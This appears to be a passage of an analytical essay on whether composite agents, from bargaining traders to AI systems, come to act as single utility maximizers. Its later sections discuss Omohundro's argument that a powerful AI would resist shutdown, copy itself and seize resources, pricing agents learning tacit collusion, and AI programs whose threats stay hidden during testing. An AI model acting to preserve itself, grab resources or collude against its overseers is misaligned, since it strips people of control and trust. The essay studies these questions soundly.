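- Alice loses 1 pepper, and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers, and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

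Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. Soares's other reply was that capable traders would accept both. Together the offers leave Alice with 2 more peppers and Bob with what he had, so she can give him one and both are better off. The market fails the sure-loss test because it passes up this gain.

The traders still have to agree on how to share the gain, and their utility functions alone don't determine the split, because nothing fixes a common scale for the two. Soares accepted this and said the traders would also need some idea of what is fair. He also accepted that many existing systems pass up sure gains.

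### The pizza contract

Soares changed Wentworth's mind, and in 2023 Wentworth and Lorell developed his reply into a general argument in *Why Not Subagents?* Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive three offers, each to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni better than mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

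Before the offers begin, they can sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. To see the effect, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. Out of 64 evenings, they would on average end up with:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
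| Both give up the veto | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.34 | 3.25 |
| John always does, David with probability 2/3 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

If both give up the veto for certain, they eat anchovy less often, and David gains very little. He would lose if he liked anchovy slightly more. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the two draw lots when they sign. With the probabilities in the last row, anchovy is as common as before, and the only change is that pepperoni replaces three of the mushroom pizzas. John and David both gain from that, whatever utilities underlie their rankings.

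If the lot requires David to give up his veto, the pair has a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Otherwise the ranking has one gap, because the pair keeps whichever of anchovy and pepperoni it already has. Wentworth and Lorell treat this gap as a tie, so a utility function still fits the pair's choices.

The same argument applies in general. Whenever the whole prefers one option to another and can't rank some third option against either, a contract like this one can make the better option more likely and the worse one less likely. The parts can gain from further contracts until no such trio is left. Any pairs the whole still can't rank then behave like ties, and it has a utility function. That function may depend on how the lots fall, so two committees with identical members can end up with different ones.

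### What Wentworth and Lorell assume

They present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous one, and admit several assumptions:

- *Shared beliefs.* John and David expect the same offers. If they disagree about how often each swap will come up, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although they could perhaps bet on the difference.
- *Foresight only when signing.* The two think ahead about the contract but not about the trades. If John thought ahead during the evening, he would refuse to swap the cheese for anchovy at the first offer, since he could expect about 2.9 by waiting and only 2.3 by accepting.
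- *Fixed values.* Once the parts do think ahead, a topping's value depends on how many offers are left and which ones they expect. The contract then has to specify a policy instead of one ranking of toppings.
- *Successful bargaining.* Any contract is possible, and the parts never fail to agree on one.

The assumption about foresight matters most for single agents with incomplete preferences. An agent that expects to be offered pepperoni later can plan to accept anchovy first, as Thornley's policy allows, and *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows that such planning can avoid losses without completing the agent's preferences. The argument for contracting is stronger when something with foresight sets up a system that will trade without foresight. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or a training process could play this role.

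### A contract without a court

John and David also have to keep the contract. If they have a mushroom pizza and someone offers to trade it for anchovy, John would want to veto the trade, even though he gave up that right in the contract.

A simpler version with the same utilities shows when he can be trusted. Suppose they meet every week and get one offer, which is equally likely to be a trade of their mushroom pizza for anchovy or of their anchovy pizza for pepperoni. If John gives way in the first case, he loses 1 and David gains 2. If David gives way in the second, he loses 1 and John gains 2. The contract is therefore an exchange of favors, much like the running game.

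If either of them uses a veto he gave up, both go back to using all their vetoes forever. Keeping the contract is worth an average of 0.5 a week to each, and breaking it saves 1 today, so it holds if

0.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

As usual with repeated dealings, each person will keep the contract only if its future gains are worth at least as much as what they would gain by reneging. With a weekly discount factor of 0.9, the contract holds easily. But if an offer came only one week in ten, the future gains would be worth 0.45, which is less than the loss from giving way, so the first person who had to give way would refuse. At this discount factor, the contract holds only if offers come in at least 22% of weeks.

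Traders need hardly any patience to keep some contracts. Soares imagines a market that will get one of two offers with equal probability. Either Alice gains $1 million and Bob loses $1, or the other way round, and they can't pay each other. Both would like to agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes. If this happens only once, the loser saves $1 by breaking the agreement, though Soares thinks sufficiently smart agents would keep it anyway. Purely self-interested traders would keep it too if they saw even a two-in-a-million chance of another such offer after each one.

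Drawing lots is harder to enforce. Suppose four out of five offers are pepperoni for anchovy, so David would have to give way four times as often as John. If David always did, he would lose an average of 0.4 a week, and no amount of patience would make that worthwhile. Under Wentworth and Lorell's method, he would give way with probability 1/4, so that the two give way equally often and each gains 0.2 a week.

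In their version, however, the lots are drawn only once, at the signing. If the draw commits David to giving way every time, he loses 0.4 a week from then on. If it lets him keep his veto, John gives way for nothing in return and loses 0.2 a week. Whoever loses the draw does better by returning to the old vetoes, so without a court to enforce it, the contract collapses as soon as they know the result.

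John and David can avoid this by drawing again at every offer. Each then always expects to gain 0.2 a week in future, and the contract holds if δ is at least 5/6. But the pair accepts pepperoni in place of anchovy in some weeks and refuses it in others, so it fails the same-choice test unless the result of the draw counts as part of the situation. With a court to enforce a single draw, they would have had one lasting ranking.

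Even a contract that doesn't require drawing lots is less stable than a ranking. Suppose offers are evenly balanced again and the pizzeria stops selling pepperoni. John would now get nothing in return for giving way on anchovy, so he takes back his veto. The pair used to swap mushroom for anchovy but now refuses, even though the menu has lost only a third topping. A court would have held John to his promise and preserved the ranking.

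Money solves much of this. If the utilities in the pizza table were sums of money, John could pay David 1.5 immediately each time David gave way, and David could do the same for John. They would not need to draw lots or make a promise about the future. The pair would then rank toppings by total utility, which gives the same order as the contract.

Two results about risk sharing describe more generally what happens without a court when people with uncertain incomes help each other in bad years. Full insurance requires fixed Pareto weights, so a pair that achieves it chooses as one agent would. *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment* considers self-enforcing agreements, meaning those that are subgame-perfect equilibria. If at least one fully efficient agreement is self-enforcing, every efficient self-enforcing agreement eventually becomes fully efficient, and the lack of a court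 stops mattering. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing Without Commitment* (1996) finds that people reach full insurance in the long run if they are patient enough, but not otherwise.

These results are the best theoretical support for the idea that parts can become a single maximizer without a court to enforce their agreement. But they apply only if the parts choose an efficient agreement, and the folk theorem also permits many inefficient ones.

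Giving up a veto can also shift power, and a part that gains power may use it to ignore its side of the bargain. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames this problem for many inefficient policies. For example, citizens might be willing to compensate a ruler for giving up a harmful monopoly, but nobody outside the bargain can force whoever holds power afterward to keep paying. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups did better when their members had more ways to commit themselves, even if using them meant redistributing power.

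### Tastes that the parts keep secret

So far John and David have known each other's tastes. Suppose David secretly likes pepperoni better than anchovy. If he pretends otherwise, he can get John to give up a veto in exchange for a concession that is no loss to David. John may suspect this and turn down a contract that would have helped them both if David had been honest.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that sometimes no bargaining procedure can overcome this kind of problem. In their model, a seller and a buyer each privately know what an object is worth to them. If the ranges of their possible values overlap, and any value within each range could occur, no voluntary procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does without an outside subsidy.

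If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best procedure leads to a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The two can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 then asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. About 44% of beneficial trades fail this way. These are the least valuable ones, so the pair still gets 84% of the possible gains. Making every beneficial trade happen would take a subsidy of 1/6, which is as much as the trades are worth on average.

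The theorem doesn't cover all bargains. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every beneficial trade. The lottery over vetoes also avoids part of the problem, because it benefits John and David however strongly they feel. They only need to know each other's rankings. But many different contracts would benefit them both, and they can still fail to agree on one if they keep their tastes secret.

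Repetition helps if tastes keep changing. *Efficiency in repeated trade with hidden valuations* (Athey and Miller, 2007) studies a buyer and seller who trade repeatedly and draw new values each time. In its example, a pair with a limited credit line can get 90.1% of the possible gains with a discount factor of 0.67 and 98.9% with 0.95, compared with 75% under the best fixed price. These figures assume that honesty must be a trader's best choice even after learning the other's value. Under the usual, weaker requirement, patient traders can get all the possible gains.

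The tastes of a composite agent's parts are probably persistent. John, for example, is unlikely to form a new opinion of anchovies every week. *Mechanisms for Repeated Trade* (Skrzypacz and Toikka) shows that efficient voluntary trade is possible only if values aren't too persistent. It also shows that meeting more often may not help, even where greater patience would.

### Contracts that cost too much

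Agreements also take effort. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weekly contract is worth 5 to each member, so they won't sign it if the effort of drawing it up exceeds their combined gain of 10. A committee with ten toppings has 45 pairs to consider, and some gaps will be too small to be worth closing.

Wentworth and Lorell see the remaining gaps as a business opportunity. Most economists deny that real markets behave like one agent. If those economists are right, someone could arrange the missing contracts and charge for the service, so Wentworth and Lorell ask why they aren't rich yet. But they also expect that designing such contracts and explaining them to customers would be most of the work. That work costs money, so a market can keep any gap that would cost more to close than closing it would earn. Their argument is therefore better evidence that large gaps should be rare than that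 none exist.

A whole that does close its gaps may still have a utility function unlike any of its parts'. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when a weighted sum of people's utility functions has the same form as the functions being summed. For nearly all the forms that economists use, it does only if the people are alike. Suppose two partners share every reward, and each has a constant degree of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how much someone dislikes risks in proportion to wealth. One partner's degree is 0.2 and the other's is 0.8. With equal weights, the pair's degree is 0.5 when the reward is 1 but 0.24 when it is 100. An outsider who assumed that the pair's utility function had the same form as the partners' would predict the pair's choices badly.

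### Parts that can rewrite themselves

Wentworth and Lorell's argument covers parts that change their own preferences as well as parts that sign contracts. If John could make himself like anchovy better than mushroom, he would no longer want his veto back. The pair could then draw lots once and keep the resulting ranking even if pepperoni were taken off the menu. Parts that can change their preferences in this way can keep a bargain without a court, patience or threats.

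John and David still have to actually make the change. In the weekly game with balanced offers, both gain an average of 0.5 if both rewrite themselves. If only John does, he loses 0.5 and David gains 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so they need a way to make each change depend on the other. They might let someone they trust rewrite both of them at once, or, if they are programs, read each other's code and make each edit take effect only if the other does.

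The ability to bind oneself can also prevent a bargain. John could rewrite himself to reject any contract in which he gives way more than half as often as David. If David has already done the same with the roles reversed, they will never sign anything, even though both would have accepted equal terms before. Reading each other's code would help here too, if they did so before committing themselves, and it could reveal tastes they might otherwise lie about.

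## What this means for predictions about advanced AI

If John and David were programs that could rewrite themselves, they could keep a bargain without a court. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that self-modification will go much further, and that almost every sufficiently powerful AI will improve itself until it acts as an expected-utility maximizer. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It would resist being switched off, because it couldn't win games while off, and it would copy itself to other machines and take resources to play more chess.

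Omohundro thinks composite agents also tend to become rational over time, and that their irrational behavior often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. If he is right, an outsider could predict a lot about an advanced AI without knowing anything about its parts.

### The argument and its premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, developed the argument further. It has three premises:

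1. *Loss.* An agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes give up something it values for nothing.
2. *Pressure.* Whatever makes an AI highly capable will also remove such losses.
3. *Content.* The utility function that remains will be about results in the world, such as games won.

The premises about loss and pressure imply that a highly capable AI will act as an expected-utility maximizer. The prediction that it will protect itself and gather resources also depends on the premise about content.

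*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports the premise about loss with the example of a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one life but turns down a $100,000 machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money. An administrator who never wastes money like this must act as if a life had a single price, at least when the options are small compared with his budget.

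Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* defends the premise that agents face pressure to become coherent, even if no one values rationality for its own sake. An agent with circular preferences might spend $150 on three taxi rides that take it back to where it started. Even an agent made up of shifting drives could notice this and try to change. Its programmers would object to the wasted money, and training by reward would favor a version that stayed where it was.

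Arbital's conclusion is more modest than Omohundro's. Perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent, so Arbital predicts only that people won't be able to name, in advance, a large inconsistency that sets back the AI's goals. If people could easily find one, the AI could find and remove it too.

### Where a composite agent with memory doesn't fit

The premise about loss fails for some composite agents. No fixed Pareto weights describe the behavior of the household that punishes with penance, but nothing it could do instead would be better for both spouses. The family that refuses the travel agent's offers has circular preferences, yet it keeps its holiday without paying anything. Thornley makes a broader form of this objection when he claims that there are no coherence theorems.

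Memory would also prevent a loss in one of Arbital's own examples, which resembles the lottery with 100 tickets. Someone pays a cent to switch to a riskier gamble, then another cent to switch back after the first of two dice has landed. If she remembered her plan and carried it out, as Machina's chooser would, she would not pay the second cent.

Feuding parts do suffer losses, so the premise about pressure matters more for them. But removing a loss can also remove the cooperation that depended on it. Suppose two programs with the payoffs of the running game spend 2% of their time punishing each other's slips, as the forgiving household does. Engineers notice this and stop it by deleting every record of a defection. Neither program can now punish the other, so if both respond to their incentives, both defect all the time and their average payoff falls from 1.94 to 0. Engineers who understood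 the punishment's purpose could replace it with automatic fines, or give both programs the same target.

The premise about content has the most serious problem. A utility function that includes the parts' promises to each other fits any household with fixed threats, but it ranks feuding highest whenever the promise is 0. Suppose Omohundro's robot consists of two such programs, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the threat of permanent defection, and each gets 0 if the robot is off. While they cooperate, each would lose 20 if the robot were shut down, so both have reason to resist. After a defection, each expects 0 whether the robot is on or off, so neither does. Whether the robot protects itself therefore depends on whether one of its programs has already defected.

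Omohundro argues that an AI will normally protect its utility function from change, but he credits Carl Shulman with pointing out an exception: the AI might gain by adding a taste for retribution and revealing this to others. In the running game, a victim who valued retribution at more than 20 would refuse to call off a permanent feud. The threat would then hold whatever the two parts said to each other, and the parts could form a very wasteful whole even though each maximized a utility function.

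### Whether an AI would bother to avoid exploitation

A loss caused by inconsistent preferences changes an agent only if someone or something acts on it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself: it can detect the inconsistency, it can change its own preferences, the likely loss is large enough to deserve attention, and it sees that loss as a reason to become consistent. AI Impacts concludes that agents face some pressure toward consistency, but that this pressure may often be too weak to matter.

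This pressure is stronger when the parts' punishments are more wasteful. Suppose again that slips happen in 2% of cooperative months and the discount factor is 0.9. A redesign that bound the parts to cooperate would be worth about 3 to each part under the threat of permanent defection, but only about 0.17 under penance. Pressure strong enough to eliminate the threat of permanent defection might therefore leave penance in place.

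Critics of the argument add that an inconsistency does no harm if nobody exploits it. Boards of successful companies decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet competition hasn't eliminated such boards. People who try to exploit others usually rely on lies, threats or better information, and a consistent utility function doesn't protect against those. An AI might therefore gain more from learning to spot fraud than from making its preferences more consistent.

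Making circular preferences consistent can even look like a loss beforehand. Suppose the family of three with circular preferences hires an agent to book its holidays and gives the agent the consistent ranking sea, mountains, city. The agent will pay to exchange a city holiday for one by the sea, although a majority of the family prefers the city to the sea. An AI with circular preferences would have the same problem when designing a successor with consistent ones.

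Defenders can reply that advanced AI will face much stronger pressure than company boards do. Omohundro points out that competitors and natural selection can act only on weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, whereas an AI that examines its own design can look for all of them. He allows that the AI might leave some weaknesses in place if removing them took too many resources. AI Impacts adds that inconsistency wastes effort even when no one exploits it. For example, two people who want to go to different places won't get far if they keep taking turns at the wheel.

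These replies make it likely that capable AIs will avoid large and obvious waste. They give weaker support to the claim that such AIs will have a single utility function, because penance and side payments also avoid waste. Training can correct only behavior that occurs during training or is similar to behavior that does, so a threat that no part has had to carry out may survive unchanged.

Arbital itself lists several exceptions. Optimization might leave some kinds of inconsistency in place, and others might do no damage. Someone might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware, and then prevent it from modifying itself. Arbital therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if an advanced AI turned out not to be coherent.

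### When an AI system has parts

In *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, Conitzer asks whether a network of self-driving cars is one agent or many. The cars might share all their data but act for different owners, or share one objective but keep their data private. A single car can also be divided into different agents over time, if it works for whoever currently owns it or loses its data when it is sold.

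The cars have a motive to cheat one another only if their aims differ, but a tiny difference can be enough. In one of Conitzer's games, two agents each provide half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The service is only as good as the worse half. If they choose the same quality, each gets that number plus 11. Otherwise, the agent that chose the lower number gets that number plus 22, and the other gets only the lower number.

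At 100 each, both get 111. But either could get 112 by dropping to 90, and both have the same incentive to go lower at every level above 0. If they play once, the only equilibrium without randomizing is 0 for both, which gives them 11 each.

Repetition can easily fix this. If both agents threaten to provide quality 0 forever after any shortfall, undercutting gains 1 now and loses 100 in every later round. The threat works if each agent thinks there is even a 1% chance of another round. But the agents need to remember what happened and be able to respond to it.

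A team of AI models can meet all these conditions if engineers give each model its own instructions and score, let it read a log of what the others did, and allow it to refuse work. If the models instead share one score and start every job with an empty memory, they have no conflicting goals and no past behavior to respond to. The team may still fail through bad communication, but not because the models are punishing each other.

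Whether agents cooperate can also depend on how they are connected. Conitzer describes 2015 work with Catherine Moon on agents who hear about a defection only after a delay, as news spreads through a network. In their simulations on random networks, a change in the benefits of cooperation or in the discount factor could make the agents switch from complete defection to complete cooperation. In a later example, two people who sit on the same two committees can sustain cooperation if each chairs one, but not if the same person chairs both or if they serve together on only one.

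Copies of one model might cooperate without any threats. Suppose a program in the running game assigns probability *q* to the other program making the same choice, and treats its own choice as evidence of the other's. Its expected payoff is then 3*q* − 1 from cooperating and 3 − 3*q* from defecting, so it cooperates if *q* is at least 2/3. A program that counts only what its choice causes would defect even against a perfect copy. Conitzer also describes programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if the two are identical.

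In a single neural network, training usually adjusts all the weights to improve one score, so no component receives a separate payoff for "defecting". A component also normally keeps no record of what another did in an earlier run. The actor-critic system has two parts with separate targets, but neither is built to punish the other. Some skeptics think even a human mind is poorly described as several agents. They expect the components of early general AI systems to differ in their abilities and tendencies without having aims of their own.

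### AI systems as coalitions

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, once argued that as AIs became more intelligent, their goals would become more systematic, until each AI maximized one simple thing. In *Coalitional agency* he says this might not happen, because people may prevent it and so may the AIs, since keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it. Omohundro expects AIs to protect a single utility function for the same reason. But if each part of an AI protects its own goal, the parts have reason to resist a merger.

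Agents might fear merging into a single utility maximizer because one of them could end up with nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing a cake, and each values every slice equally, however many they already have. If they merge into an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives every slice to whoever has the larger weight. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent to who gets the slices, so the smallest bribe could decide the division.

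Equal weights look better if the amount of ingredients needed to serve each person varies. Suppose each day's ingredients can make either three slices for one person or one slice for the other, and chance decides each day which person could get three. The merged agent always gives all the ingredients to that person, so each gets 1.5 slices a day on average. If they split the ingredients equally every day, each would average only 1. Both would therefore accept the merger if they could be sure that the weights would stay equal. But a part that gained control of the merged agent could change them, and without a court to enforce the agreement, the other part might prefer to keep some power of its own, even if that caused some waste.

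*Hierarchical Agency* argues that the lack of a good mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents is a critical gap in AI safety. It calls for a theory in which the whole and its parts are the same kind of object, so that parts can have parts of their own. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract doesn't qualify, because a contract isn't an agent.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) proposes a theory that meets this condition. The theory treats an agent as a list of probabilities for possible outcomes, and defines the agent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To combine agents, the theory raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales the products so that they add up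 to 1 across all outcomes. This is equivalent to adding the agents' utilities with fixed Pareto weights and turning the totals back into probabilities.

An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own. The following example shows two agents with equal weights:

| | Sea | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 8% | 2% |
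| Second agent | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Combined by multiplying | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Combined by averaging | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Each agent's expected utility is −0.375 on its own, −0.360 after multiplying their probabilities and −0.417 after averaging them. Multiplying helps because it shifts probability toward the sea, which both agents favor, and away from the options they disagree about. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never make some agents better off without making another worse off. Multiplying can't either when two agents have different probabilities and there are only two outcomes, but with three or more outcomes it can benefit everyone. Even then, for some groups of agents, no choice of weights benefits them all.

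The theory also offers an explanation for why training a model to play a helpful character might strengthen a hostile opposite, which AI researchers call the Waluigi effect. Under the theory, bringing out the hostile character and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the helpful one does.

The theory fits the mathematics of neural networks well. Most networks that choose among options turn a list of scores into probabilities, and any way of splitting those scores into a sum corresponds to combining agents by multiplying their probabilities. But one can split the same scores in infinitely many ways, so a mathematically valid split doesn't show that the network contains agents with those aims. Lee and colleagues also analyze the network at one fixed moment, so their agents can't promise, remember or retaliate. The theory shows when parts could gain from a merger,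 but not whether they would keep to it without outside enforcement.

### Experiments on AI systems

Programs can learn to punish without anyone teaching them. In the best-known example, published in 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and his co-authors let simple pricing programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market, without any way to communicate. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. Like the forgiving household, the pair set prices that depended on what the two had done before.

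Language models later showed similar behavior. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 settled on high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were. In experiments that Elif Akata's team first reported in 2023, GPT-4 never cooperated again in a repeated prisoner's dilemma after the other player had defected once. These models are now old, so the results show that AI systems can behave this way but don't establish that current teams do.

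In 2025, Mantas Mazeika's group looked for a utility function inside individual language models by asking each model to choose between many pairs of described outcomes. Larger models' choices fit a single utility function better and were less often circular. This is some evidence for Omohundro's prediction, but choices between descriptions don't show what a model would do after a partner broke an agreement.

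Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured consistency differently. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split each model's error into bias, which comes from making the same mistake every time, and variance, which comes from results that differ between attempts. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

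On every task, error-incoherence was higher where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions need more reasoning. But when Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the longer ones were still much less consistent than the shorter ones, although about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were equally or less consistent, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The networks seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

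Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is reasonable for tasks like theirs, but error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, can rise even as a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a model passes a programming test half the time, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average squared error is 0.5, of which 0.25 is bias and 0.25 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 50%. If a better model passes 90% of the time, its error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%.

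The tasks also had clear targets. Hägele and colleagues warn that if designers train a model toward the wrong target, consistent errors could dominate as the model improves. Because the repeated attempts were independent, the experiment couldn't show whether a model reacts to what happened on an earlier task.

Hägele and colleagues also tested the effect of combining parts, by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the model that passes 90% of the time, averaging nine attempts would cut the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 50%. So copies without separate aims can form a steadier whole without threats or bargains. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because it usually can't undo its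 actions and try again.

### Steady behavior before the first dispute

Suppose a company tests two programs that play Conitzer's quality game and threaten each other with quality 0 forever. Both deliver a quality of 100 in all 100 test jobs. The company could easily conclude that it has a single agent that cares about quality.

If a fault causes one program to fall short on 1% of jobs, there is a 37% chance that 100 tests will miss it. Over the next 500 jobs, the chance that the program falls short at least once is more than 99%. After the first shortfall, both programs deliver quality 0, and each gets 11 per job instead of 111. Both programs have the same aims and strategies as before, but the company might wrongly conclude that the AI's goals have changed, or that it was hiding its real goals during the tests.

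The company could also cause the collapse by trying to make the system safer. If it removes the programs' ability to respond to a shortfall with poor work, it removes the threat that kept both at 100. If it replaces one program with a model that always delivers 100, the other does best by dropping to 90. The same can happen if the company erases the programs' records between jobs or announces which job will be the last. A utility maximizer that cared only about quality would have no reason to behave differently in any of these cases.

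The company could use these differences to test a copy of the system before relying on it. It could insert a false record of a shortfall, take away an option the programs never use, or announce a final job. A sudden drop in quality would suggest that threats had kept the programs cooperating. If nothing changed after the company removed one unused option, that would be weaker evidence against threats, because the programs might have another threat that works just as well.
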